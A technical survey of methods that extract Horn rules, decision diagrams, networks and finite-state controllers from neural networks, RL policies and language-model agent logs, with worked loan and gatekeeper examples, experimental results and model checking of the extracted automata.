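A loan model might have three features: whether the applicant wants a large loan, has debts, and has a guarantor. If the network has learned the rules debt → guarantor and large → guarantor, it rejects applications without a guarantor when the applicant has debts or wants a large loan, and approves the rest.

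In 1992, Dana Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt published an algorithm that finds such rules. It starts with no rules, so its first hypothesis approves everything. It keeps a list of rejected inputs, each of which supplies the condition of a rule. Its conclusion is the set of features shared by all approved counterexamples that meet the condition. Until such a counterexample appears, the rule rejects every input that meets the condition.

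When the teacher returns a rejected input as a counterexample, the learner compares it with each stored input and takes the overlap, meaning the features that are true in both. If the overlap is smaller than the stored input and the network rejects it too, the overlap replaces the stored input. If this works for none of them, the learner adds the counterexample to the list. Here is one possible run on the loan model:

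| Counterexample | Network's answer | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| large, debt | reject | large and debt → reject |
| debt | reject | debt → reject |
| debt, guarantor | approve | debt → guarantor |
| large | reject | debt → guarantor; large → reject |
| large, guarantor | approve | debt → guarantor; large → guarantor |

The fourth step shows why the learner needs membership queries. The stored input is now debt alone, which has no overlap with large, so the learner asks about an application with none of the three features. Because the network approves it, the two rejections must have different causes, and the learner starts a second rule.

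The algorithm stops because each stored input violates a different rule of the target, so the list never has more entries than the target has rules. Each replacement removes a feature from a condition, and each approved counterexample removes something from a conclusion. For n features and r rules, counting rules with the same condition as one, the learner receives at most (2n + 1)r counterexamples and asks at most (n + 1)r² membership queries. An analyst could try all eight loan applications by hand, but 26 features have 67 million combinations. Learning ten rules over those features would take at most 530 counterexamples and 2,700 membership queries.

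### Why a network is rarely a Horn formula

A set of Horn rules can describe a network exactly only if the overlap of any two accepted inputs is also accepted. Networks need not meet this condition. Suppose another loan model requires every applicant to have either a steady income or a guarantor. It approves an applicant with only an income and one with only a guarantor, but rejects the overlap of the two applications, which has neither.

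Any Horn rule that rejects the empty application also rejects one of the two approved ones. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) shows that in such cases the 1992 algorithm may never stop. The teacher can keep returning the same rejected input, and each time the learner adds rules that it must withdraw after seeing the next approved inputs.

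Their solution is to learn the Horn envelope, which consists of all the Horn rules that hold for every input the network accepts. For the second loan model, the envelope is the single rule debt → guarantor. It approves the empty application, which the network rejects, but agrees with the network on the other seven. An envelope never rejects an input that the network accepts, so its only possible error is to accept one that the network rejects.

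Blum and colleagues find the envelope by having the learner store the approved counterexamples. If a rejected input is exactly the overlap of some of them, no Horn rule can exclude it, so the learner adds a special rule that excludes only that input. The special rules stop the teacher from returning the same inputs again, and the learner leaves these rules out of the envelope.

If there are k such inputs, r + k replaces r in the two limits above. The increase is small for a network that is nearly a Horn formula, but k can be enormous. For example, a single neuron can compute a vote that accepts an input if at least 13 of its 26 features are true. Every combination of features is an overlap of accepted inputs, so the envelope contains no rules, even though the neuron rejects about 28 million combinations.

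A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem in general. Blum and colleagues prove that learning envelopes efficiently is at least as hard as learning arbitrary ANDs of ORs. For each original feature, their proof adds a second feature that represents its absence. The requirement "income or guarantor" then becomes the Horn rule that "no income" and "no guarantor" must not both be true. Membership queries probably don't make ANDs of ORs easy to learn, for the same cryptographic reasons as with ORs of ANDs.

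### Occupations and pronouns in BERT

Blum and colleagues tested the approach on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that fill in a missing word. They used 26 features: five periods of birth, nine places (mostly continents), ten occupations and two genders. At most one feature of each kind could be true. The occupations came from a list of 60 with strong gender associations in BERT.

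For a membership query, a program turned the features into a sentence. For example, a female dancer from Africa born after 1970 became "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer." The model accepted the input if it filled the blank with the pronoun that matched the gender, in this case "She". Random inputs replaced equivalence queries, with a limit of 50, 100 or 200 such queries per run.

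The table shows what the rules imply about each model's pronouns. It includes the rules that appeared in at least seven of ten runs with the limit of 200. A dash means no rule about that combination appeared often enough.

| Occupation and pronoun | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, "he" | never | never | never | never |
| Priest, footballer, banker or mathematician, "she" | never | never | never | never |
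| Lawyer, "she" | never | only in Australia | never | never |
| Diplomat, "she" | never | never | never | only in Oceania |
| Dancer, "he" | not in Europe, North America or South America | never | not in Africa or Oceania | never |
| Singer, "he" | – | never | – | not if born 1951–1970 |

The five "never" rules shared by all the models appeared in every run. They match the results of a simpler test, in which Blum and colleagues averaged the difference between the probabilities of "He" and "She" over sentences about real people. For one of these people, a male nurse from Germany, a model gave "She" a probability of 79 percent and "He" 7 percent. The rules don't show how large such differences are, because a membership query returns only yes or no.

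The "never" rules are also weaker findings than they sound, because the algorithm assumes that a combination is impossible until an accepted example contradicts it. A rule may survive because the random tests missed the exceptions. The rules that mention places and periods are the most doubtful, since some depend on only a few sentences. The template's wording also matters, since earlier research found that changing the tense of such a sentence changes the associations between gender and occupation.

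This experiment had only 660 possible sentences, from six periods, ten places and eleven occupations, counting "unknown" as a value. Running a model on all of them would have answered every query with certainty, whereas the runs with 200 equivalence queries took 12 to 16 hours on average. Query learning would be more useful with more features, when there are too many sentences to try them all.

### Ontologies

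An ontology defines concepts through their relations to one another, which Horn rules over a fixed list of features can't easily express. Ozaki (2021), in *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies*, gives the example of penicillamine nephropathy, which an ontology can define as a renal disease that has some kidney structure as its site and the drug penicillamine as its cause.

To learn an ontology, the learner asks about statements instead of inputs. In a membership query, it asks whether a statement such as "every penicillamine nephropathy is a renal disease" follows from the target ontology. A counterexample is a statement that follows from the target or the hypothesis, but not both. Ozaki writes that the teacher is usually an expert in the subject but can also be a neural network.

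A language model could answer such questions directly, without a template that turns features into sentences. But its answers may not fit any ontology. For example, if it answers yes to "every A is a B" and "every B is a C" but no to "every A is a C", no ontology can reproduce all three answers. Horn rules pose a similar problem, since the answers have to be consistent under overlaps.

Trying every statement is also impossible, because even a tiny ontology can have infinitely many consequences. For example, "every person has a parent who is a person" implies that every person has a grandparent, a great-grandparent and so on. But once the learner has an ontology in ELH, the simple ontology language that Ozaki discusses, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a statement follows from it.

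### TREPAN and decision trees

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik took a more pragmatic approach in the mid-1990s with TREPAN, which describes a network with a decision tree. Each inner node tests the input, and each leaf gives a classification. For the first loan model, a tree could test whether the applicant has debts or wants a large loan, and only if so, test whether the applicant has a guarantor.

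Ordinary decision-tree learners run short of data because each test splits the training examples into smaller groups. When too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to it and uses the network to label them. It then chooses the test that best separates the classes. TREPAN first extends the tree where the expected gain in agreement with the network is largest, so an analyst can stop while the tree is still readable.

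TREPAN's tests can also require that at least m of n conditions hold. This suits neural networks, because a neuron adds up evidence in a similar way. The 13-of-26 vote has no useful Horn rules, but a single m-of-n test describes it.

TREPAN asks membership queries but no equivalence queries, so the tree is only an approximation of the network.

### A solver that answers equivalence queries

If a network is small enough, a program can answer equivalence queries about it exactly. Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi showed this in 2019 with binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1. Each neuron checks whether at least a certain number of conditions hold, so a program can translate the network into a logical formula.

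Their learner builds a binary decision diagram, which resembles a decision tree but tests the features in a fixed order and merges identical parts. For the first loan model, the diagram tests for a large loan, then for debts if necessary, and both branches share a test for a guarantor. The diagram is closely related to a DFA that reads the features as a word of fixed length. Two partial inputs can lead to the same node if the network gives them the same answer whenever their remaining features match, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

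For an equivalence query, a program also translates the diagram into a formula, and a SAT solver searches for an input on which the two formulas differ. Any input it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the diagram agrees with the network on all the inputs under consideration.

*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) states that learning a diagram with n nodes and m features takes n equivalence queries and 6n² + n log m membership queries. For 1,000 nodes and 64 features, the solver has to answer 1,000 equivalence queries, and the network has to be run about six million times. The solver is the bottleneck because its task is NP-complete.

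In practice, the method worked only for very small networks, with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, and only near a given image. Learning a diagram for all images that differed from the given one in at most six pixels took 403 seconds. That region contains about 83 million of the 2⁶⁴ possible images, so the diagram does not describe the network's behavior on the vast majority of inputs.

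### Compiling the network without learning

White-box access makes the queries unnecessary. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds a small diagram for each neuron directly from the weights and combines the diagrams layer by layer. This took about 3 seconds for a somewhat larger network with 64 inputs, at the same distance of six pixels. For a network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers, it took about four minutes on average, for a region of roughly 300 trillion images.

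The construction covered the whole input space only for the smallest networks. With 36 inputs, it took three hours and produced about 153 million nodes. With 64 inputs, it did not finish within the eight-hour limit. These two networks classified only 27 and 49 percent of handwritten digits correctly, so even weak classifiers can be hard to describe exactly.

A program can count the inputs that a diagram accepts, so even a diagram that nobody can read is useful. Zhang and colleagues used this to count exactly how many images a network misclassifies near a given image. They then checked an older tool that estimates this number with a PAC-style guarantee. The estimate was outside the promised range in 26 of 115 cases (about 23%), slightly more than the 20% that the guarantee allows.

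### Recovering a network's weights from its answers

A learner can also reconstruct a network as another network. Daniely and Granot prove this for ReLU networks in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021). A ReLU is a neuron that outputs max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The inputs here are real numbers, and each query returns the network's exact numerical output instead of a yes or no.

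The output of such a network is linear except where a neuron switches on or off. For example, a network with one input x might compute 2·max(0, x − 3) + max(0, 1 − x). Its slope is −1 below x = 1, then 0, then 2 above x = 3. The learner can measure the slope at any point with two nearby queries and find the two bends by binary search. It gets the strength of each neuron from the change in slope, which is 1 at the first bend and 2 at the second.

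A bend does not reveal on which side of it the neuron is active. Trying every combination of sides would take exponential time in the number of neurons. Daniely and Granot avoid this by choosing a side arbitrarily and correcting the result with a linear term. In the example, the learner might return

max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 3) − x + 1.

One of its neurons faces the other way, but the function is the same for every x.

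With d inputs, each bend is a flat boundary in d dimensions. The learner finds a point on it and measures the slopes on both sides in every direction. The difference between the two sets of slopes gives the neuron's input weights, up to a common factor. For a network with one hidden layer, the number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of weights in that layer, plus a smaller term for the binary searches. The method works for any number of neurons and fails only for exceptional choices of weights, such as those that make two bends coincide.

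Daniely and Granot extend the result to networks with two hidden layers, provided the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs and each of its neurons always affects the output. The second condition holds for most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. The algorithm works out which layer each bend comes from, then removes the first layer and treats the rest as a smaller network.

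These theorems guarantee agreement on every input without any equivalence queries, because the kind of function to be learned is specified in advance. They assume more than the earlier methods do. The algorithm compares slopes for exact equality, so rounding errors could lead to wrong results, and it needs numbers that a network returning only its final decision would not provide.

The recovered network is no easier to understand than the original. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, it has 78,400 weights in its first layer alone, and the analyst cannot read a rule such as debt → guarantor from any of them. The analyst now has white-box access to an equivalent network but would still have to extract a readable description from it.

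## Extracting controllers from policies and agents that act

An analyst who queries a classifier chooses every input. When a policy plays a game, steers a robot or works at a command line, its next input depends partly on its last output. This affects both what an extracted model describes and what evidence an extraction method can collect.

### Histories that cannot happen

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor. At each step it observes either "free" or "wall", then goes forward or turns around. Its policy network has learned to go forward on "free" and turn around on "wall". After turning around, the robot faces back down the corridor, so it never observes "wall" twice in a row.

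No training run contained the history "wall, wall", so the network's output for it is arbitrary. Suppose it is "forward". L* would query this history while filling its table, find that "wall" leads to different actions after "free" and after "wall", and add a state. The resulting model matches the network, but the extra state makes no difference in the corridor.

But if someone leaves a box behind the robot, "wall, wall" becomes possible, and the extra state correctly predicts that the robot will drive into the box. The possible histories also depend on the policy, because a robot that failed to turn would observe "wall" again. The learner of Laumen and colleagues accepts "don't care" as an answer, so it could leave impossible histories out of the model, but someone would first have to identify them.

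Most methods for policies avoid this problem by not using queries. They build a model from runs of the policy in its environment or from existing logs. Such a model contains no states for impossible histories, but also no information about the box.

A camera almost never produces the same image twice, so the analyst must sort observations into a finite set of symbols before an automaton can read them. Many policies also choose actions at random, so a single run is not enough to determine what the policy does after a given history.

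### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller is an automaton that reads observations and chooses actions. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot et al., 2026) defines it by a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node and two functions. The action function δ(a | n, z) gives the probability of action a when the controller is in node n and observes z. The update function η(n′ | n, z) gives the probability that node n′ comes next.

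If all these probabilities are 0 or 1, the controller is a Mealy machine. The corridor robot needs only one node, because the current observation determines the action. A Moore machine would need two nodes, one for each action.

The environment in this work is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has states s that the controller cannot see directly, and an action a moves it to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The controller sees only an observation z of the current state. Together, the environment and the controller move at random between pairs of a state and a node:

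T(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) = η(n′ | n, z) × Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a).

This is a Markov chain, and if it is finite, a program can calculate exactly how often the controller reaches its goal. For a recurrent network, the analyst usually has to estimate this from simulations.

### Game-playing policies with a discrete memory

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Fern and Greydanus extracted Moore machines from recurrent networks that play Atari games. Their method is white-box and uses no queries. They ran each trained network in its game and recorded its memory vectors and the features it computed from each image. They then used these recordings to train autoencoders, networks that compress a vector and reconstruct it, and allowed only the values −1, 0 and 1 in the compressed code.

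Koul and colleagues inserted one autoencoder into the network's memory and another into its observations, so that the network ran on discrete codes. Each memory code that occurred became a state, and each observation code became a symbol. Where the insertion changed the network's behavior, they trained it further to match the original's action probabilities. They then minimized the machine, which reduced 17 or 18 codes to the correct four states on the gatekeeper's language.

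The table gives the range over four code sizes for each game.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimizing | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
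| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In the three-state Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the policy needs no memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so its actions cannot depend on the screen. It plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop. A fixed sequence of moves could keep working because the games in these experiments were deterministic. Koul and colleagues point out that this behavior is hard to notice by watching the policy play.

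The Breakout result shows a weakness of relying on recorded runs. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The discrete version of the network failed to press it and timed out, because the autoencoders reconstructed this rare situation badly. This happened even though Koul and colleagues had mixed random moves into the recordings to make them more varied.

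The minimized machines may also be small partly because the data has gaps. With 380 states and 374 observation symbols, the transition table for Pong has about 142,000 entries, and the recordings fill only those for combinations that occurred. The minimization method that Koul and colleagues cite was designed for tables with missing entries, where states can merge as long as their known entries don't conflict. The minimized machine may therefore specify transitions for combinations that the network never encountered.

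*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) notes that the conversion works the same way for policies trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation.

### When short runs are not enough

Even a complete set of short recordings can fail to identify a controller. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies controllers that do arithmetic on an unbounded grid. At each step, the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves, so its moves determine what it reads next.

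Their intended controller for binary addition has 11 states. They also constructed a 14-state controller that takes the same steps for all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. For multiplication, a wrong 38-state controller matches the intended 32-state one on all numbers of up to five digits.

Papazov and Flammarion proved earlier that no algorithm can learn every agent of this kind from polynomially many recordings of polynomial length, because the agent's moves restrict what it sees. An analyst who can feed the network any sequence of observations avoids this restriction, but may describe behavior that cannot occur.

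In practice, the networks learned the right rule surprisingly often. Some networks trained on only 25 recordings of binary addition, with at most three digits per number, correctly added 5,000-digit numbers. The longest of these calculations took about 50 million steps.

Papazov and colleagues extract controllers from such networks by grouping hidden states within ε of one another. They merge groups until every transition has a single destination. If this leads to a contradiction, they halve ε and start again. Transitions that never occurred remain undefined. In one example, the extracted graph stopped changing after 23 runs.

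Proofs written by GPT-6 Astra show that eight extracted controllers agree with the intended algorithm on every valid input, however long. Some of these controllers can simulate every Turing machine with binary input, although training used only five such machines. The undefined transitions do not affect these results, because the proofs cover every step that a valid calculation can take.

The proofs apply to the extracted controllers. Extending them to the networks requires an assumption, such as that no further run would change the extracted graph, which the experiments support but do not prove. The proofs also required exact knowledge of the intended algorithm and the environment. Someone extracting a controller to find out what a policy does would not have that algorithm to compare it with.

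### Merging recorded trajectories

Hudák and colleagues extract a controller whose performance a program can verify. They train a recurrent network on a known POMDP by reinforcement learning, record its observations and actions, and build the controller from these recordings. They treat the network as a black box but do not query it on histories they choose.

One of their two methods is Alergia, an algorithm from the 1990s. It works like RPNI, but because the actions are random, it merges two nodes of its tree when the actions that follow them do not differ significantly in a statistical test. With unlimited data, it converges to the controller underlying the network, if one exists.

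The other method trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the recorded actions. The analyst fixes the number of memory nodes in the surrogate. Running it on every combination of node and observation gives a complete controller. For combinations that never occurred in the recordings, the controller's entries are predictions that nobody has checked against the original network.

The table shows five of the seven single-POMDP tasks. Higher values are better. SAYNT is a solver that works directly from the environment model, here with a 30-minute limit. The network's value is an estimate from 512 simulations, and the controllers' values are exact. All values are averages over ten training runs, except those for SAYNT, which is deterministic.

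| Task | Environment states | Possible observations | SAYNT | Network | Alergia (nodes) | Surrogate, 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Network | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

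The controllers perform almost as well as the network, and on the larger tasks they clearly beat the solver. But a controller with only three nodes may still be hard to read. The one for Evade needs an entry for each combination of node and observation, and there are 158,000 possible observations, so it could have up to 474,000 entries.

The controller and the network can also have equal values without behaving alike, since two policies can reach the goal equally often by different routes. This hardly matters to someone who deploys the controller in place of the network, which is the purpose of the method. But an analyst who wants to know what the network does would need to compare the two policies' actions directly.

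Hudák and colleagues also trained policies that each had to work across a whole family of up to 12,000 related POMDPs. Extraction lost more performance in this setting, and in one task the gap between controller and network widened as the network improved. When they let the surrogate keep a continuous memory, it matched the network again, so the limit on memory had caused the loss.

### L* without a system to ask

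Pan and colleagues adapt L* to robots that learn from demonstrations. Their method keeps the algorithm's structure but replaces both kinds of query with searches through recorded data, which can be human demonstrations or runs of a trained policy.

A clustering algorithm sorts the robot's camera images and joint positions into symbols. A recurrent network then condenses each history of symbols and actions into a vector. To answer a "membership query" about a history, the method looks up all recorded moments with similar vectors and returns the actions and histories that followed. A returned history becomes a new state if it is not similar to any the learner has stored. Like the tolerance of Weiss and colleagues, this similarity is not transitive, so the result can depend on which histories the learner stores first.

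For an "equivalence query", the method checks whether the automaton can follow the test recordings with roughly the right actions. If it fails on one, the shortest failing part serves as a counterexample. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of state and symbol never occur in the data. L* would query them, but this method leaves them out.

The automaton gives only a rough action for each phase of a task, and another network corrects it using the current image. Pan and colleagues used an existing robot policy, FLOWER, to obtain a combined controller with about 40 percent fewer parameters. In simulation, it completed a fixed sequence of five tasks in 96.8 percent of attempts, compared with 90.6 percent for FLOWER. On a harder set of five tasks that depend on one another, it succeeded in 28.2 percent of attempts, compared with 15.9 percent for FLOWER.

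On a real robot, a controller learned from demonstrations stacked Lego bricks in 88 percent of attempts, while π0.5, a much larger commercial-scale model, did so in 59 percent. These percentages are consistent with only 17 attempts per task, in which case the learned controller would have succeeded 15 times and π0.5 10 times.

These results show that the automaton is useful for control. They are weaker evidence of how well it describes the original policy, because the correcting network can make up for the automaton's errors. The automata contain some readable structure. In the Lego task, for example, one state has a loop in which the robot keeps adjusting the brick until the image shows that it is ready to insert.

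### Testing agents against each other

An analyst can also learn a model of the environment and use it to compare agents. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler and Muškardin (2023) learn Markov decision processes from recorded interactions, then improve these models over several rounds by collecting more runs. They tested the method on four standard control problems. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, a policy computed from the learned model earned rewards similar to or higher than those of deep reinforcement learning policies.

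*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), the conference version, and Muškardin's thesis apply such models to differential testing, which means running different agents in the same situations and looking for differences in what happens. Continuous observations rarely repeat exactly, so a tester can use the learned states to decide whether two agents are in the same situation.

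Differential testing needs no normative specification. If one agent crashes in a situation where another lands safely, the crash was probably avoidable. But if both agents have the same fault, the comparison will not detect it.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a black-box method for distinguishing an agent's errors from failures on tasks that even an ideal agent could not complete.

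### Language-model agents

A language-model agent produces commands and messages, and its environment returns text. Two methods from August 2026 turn logs of these exchanges into automata. They differ mainly in how they choose the symbols and merge the states.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that tests computer security. Using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent tried to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. It made 20 attempts on each machine, with at most 20 turns per attempt.

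A language model also chose the symbols. It proposed categories for the commands and their output, merged those with similar meanings, and then labeled every step. For example, a label might record that the agent checked its permissions and found one it could exploit. The Alergia algorithm then learned a Markov chain for each virtual machine.

In one chain, the agent succeeded immediately after finding an exploitable permission in only 30 percent of cases, and otherwise explored further first. This inefficiency would be hard to see in a single log. Two other chains had 57 and 41 states, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven by keeping only the steps most relevant to success. One of these reductions merged an important step, reading a particular file, into a group of exploratory actions.

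The probabilities are estimated from little data. Twenty attempts of at most 20 turns give at most 400 steps, so the chain with 57 states had at most about seven steps per state on average. In the example above, every path in the learned chain leads to success, but even 20 successes in 20 attempts would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

The chains did contain useful information about the task. A smaller model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without help. When a program followed the chain during the attempt and suggested one step at a time, the model succeeded in 23 of 60. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the number of successes rose from 3 to 17. This comparison tests whether the chain helps with the task, not whether it predicts what the original agent would do.

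Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, choose symbols with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules replace a message that calls a tool with the tool's name, for instance, and label other messages by sender and type of content. They produce 6 to 42 symbols across 12 public datasets, including logs of software repair, web browsing and customer service.

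Their method then merges all histories that end in the same symbol. The automaton therefore always has one state per symbol plus a starting state, which gives 7 to 43 states. These numbers reflect how many kinds of action the rules distinguish, so they don't measure the complexity of the agent's strategy.

This merge can lose information, as the gatekeeper example shows. From recordings of accepted histories, the method would build three states: the start, after a 0, and after a 1. Some recordings contain 00, so the state after a 0 would have a loop on 0, and the automaton would allow any number of 0s in a row. Alergia can create several states with the same label if different behavior follows them, so it could in principle learn to count consecutive 0s.

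Knowing the last action is still enough for many predictions. Cho and colleagues gave a language model the automaton's probabilities and asked it to predict an agent's next action. On all eight datasets tested, the model was more accurate with these probabilities than with summaries of successful runs, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. On web browsing, accuracy rose from 65.5 to 81.2 percent.

They also trained a classifier to predict failure from statistics for each state, such as how often a run visits it, how long the messages are and how often errors occur. The probability that it gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one was 0.94 for customer service in telecommunications and 0.80 for software repair. Guessing would give 0.5. Whether the automaton could follow a run at all predicted failure no better than guessing.

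Predicting failure early was harder. In software repair, a simple monitor flagged runs 32 percent of the way through on average, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904. But 84 percent of these runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. A quarter of the way through, the risk scores ranked a failed run above a successful one 66 percent of the time.

Cho and colleagues also found that one automaton built from the logs of four language models could follow the runs of each. This is largely expected, because the automaton contains the transitions of all four. The models' separate automata shared most of their transitions, which is better evidence that the models behave alike. Cho and colleagues suggest that the tools and tasks determine an agent's pattern of actions more than the language model does, at least in the customer-service tests.

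### What logs leave out

The table shows what each method learns from and what its model contains for a situation that never occurred in the data.

| Method | Source of evidence | Situations that never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Koul and colleagues | Activations and actions in recorded runs | No entry, though minimizing may supply one |
| Papazov and colleagues | Activations and actions in recorded runs | Undefined |
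| Hudák and colleagues, Alergia | Recorded observations and actions | No evidence |
| Hudák and colleagues, surrogate | Recorded observations and actions | The surrogate's guess |
| Pan and colleagues | Demonstrations or recorded runs | No transition |
| Tappler and Muškardin | Recorded runs, with more collected in rounds | No evidence |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Logs | No evidence |
| Cho and colleagues | Logs | No transition |

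None of these methods lets the analyst query the policy on a chosen history. A missing transition can therefore mean that the policy would never take that action, that the situation never arose in the environment, or that too few runs were recorded. The logs alone cannot distinguish these explanations. More generally, Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough to identify every regular language.

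Cho and colleagues avoid this limit by trying to recover only which actions directly follow which. If there are r such transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then (1/p) ln(r/δ) independent runs reveal all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 51 transitions in the software-repair data, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in only one run in 10,000, it gives about 69,000. Their method also usually discards transitions that occur only once in the data, which reduces noise but could remove the only evidence of a rare and dangerous action.

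Query learning methods exist for systems with random behavior. *L\*-based learning of Markov decision processes (extended version)* describes a learner that chooses inputs and observes how often each output follows, and compares it with a variant of Alergia that learns from logs. *Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems (extended version)* (2024) extends this approach to Mealy machines with random outputs and reports that it can reduce the resources needed for learning by a factor of ten.

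An analyst could put similar queries to a language-model agent by writing an invented log, with made-up tool outputs, and sampling the agent's next action several times. This would show how the agent responds to a situation that has never occurred. But the log would also contain actions that the agent supposedly took earlier. If the agent would never have taken them, the log describes a history that would never arise in use, and the analyst may learn nothing about what the agent will actually do.

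## Checking properties on the extracted model

If a normative specification is also an automaton, a program can compare the extracted automaton with it. The program either finds a word on which the extracted automaton violates the specification or proves that no such word exists.

### The product automaton

Suppose training produces a faulty gatekeeper that locks after three unconfirmed requests in a row but opens again at the next confirmation. L* extracts a four-state automaton from it. This automaton matches the designers' except that a 1 leads from Locked back to Clear.

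The designers' automaton serves as the specification, and a violation is any word that the extracted model accepts and the specification rejects. To find one, the program forms the complement of the specification by swapping its accepting and rejecting states, which leaves Locked as the only accepting state. It then builds the product of the extracted model and this complement. Each state of the product is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and each symbol updates both. A pair is accepting if both its states are, so the product accepts exactly the violations.

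The program explores the pairs by breadth-first search, starting from the pair of starting states:

| Word | Extracted model | Specification | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Clear | Clear | no |
| 0 | One | One | no |
| 00 | Two | Two | no |
| 000 | Locked | Locked | no, both reject |
| 0001 | Clear | Locked | yes |

All other transitions from the first four pairs lead back to pairs the program has already visited. Breadth-first search reaches the nearest pairs first, so no violation is shorter than 0001. Only seven of the product's 16 pairs are reachable, and with a correct model the program would have had only four to visit.

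This check finds only words that the model wrongly accepts. To find words it wrongly rejects, the program complements the extracted model instead of the specification. Often only one of the two checks matters, because a specification need not describe the whole task. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognizes valid XML documents. No DFA can define valid XML, but for a fixed set of tags, a DFA can require that a matching closing tag eventually follows every opening tag.

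Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", and a program translates the formulas into automata. The exhaustive comparison is a form of model checking, a standard technique for software. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use for robots.

### Real and spurious violations

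The extracted automaton only predicts that the network accepts 0001, so the analyst runs the network on the word to check. If the network accepts it, the network violates the specification, even if the rest of the automaton is wrong. If the network rejects it, the violation is spurious, and L* can use the word as a counterexample to improve the automaton.

When model checking finds no violation, the analyst has no counterexample to replay on the network. If the equivalence check misses the gatekeeper's fault, which is that it reopens after eleven confirmations, L* returns the designers' automaton. That automaton satisfies the specification even though the network violates it.

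Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, work out what a clean verdict implies when the automaton is only approximately right. Let C be the set of words the network accepts, H the set the automaton accepts and B the set of forbidden words. Suppose C and H disagree on at most a fraction ε of words drawn from a distribution D. If H contains no forbidden word, then the network and the automaton disagree on every forbidden word that the network accepts. Therefore

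Pr[C ∩ B] ≤ ε.

When H does contain forbidden words, the same reasoning shows that the violation rates Pr[C ∩ B] and Pr[H ∩ B] differ by at most ε. With ε = 0.001, if the automaton's violation rate is 0.4 percent, the network's is between 0.3 and 0.5 percent. If the automaton's rate is only 0.05 percent, the network may have no violations. Even if the automaton accepts no forbidden words, the network may accept up to 1,000 of them per million words drawn from D, on average. These bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ if ε comes from random tests.

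Spurious violations can be common. Mayr and colleagues trained a recurrent network on event sequences from a car's cruise controller and checked the rule that the car may not brake before it has accelerated. Within the time limit, they extracted seven automata from the network, all of which exceeded the limit on states. Five of the seven broke the rule. But among two million random sequences, they found no rule-breaking sequence that both the network and one of these automata accepted, so the network probably obeys the rule.

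### Checking every hypothesis

Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis pointed out in 1999 that learning a complete model before checking it can waste effort. Their method, black-box checking, checks every intermediate hypothesis against the specification. If a hypothesis allows a word that violates the specification, the method runs that word on the real system. Either the system violates the specification too, or the word is a counterexample to the hypothesis, found with only one query. The method needs equivalence tests only when a hypothesis satisfies the specification.

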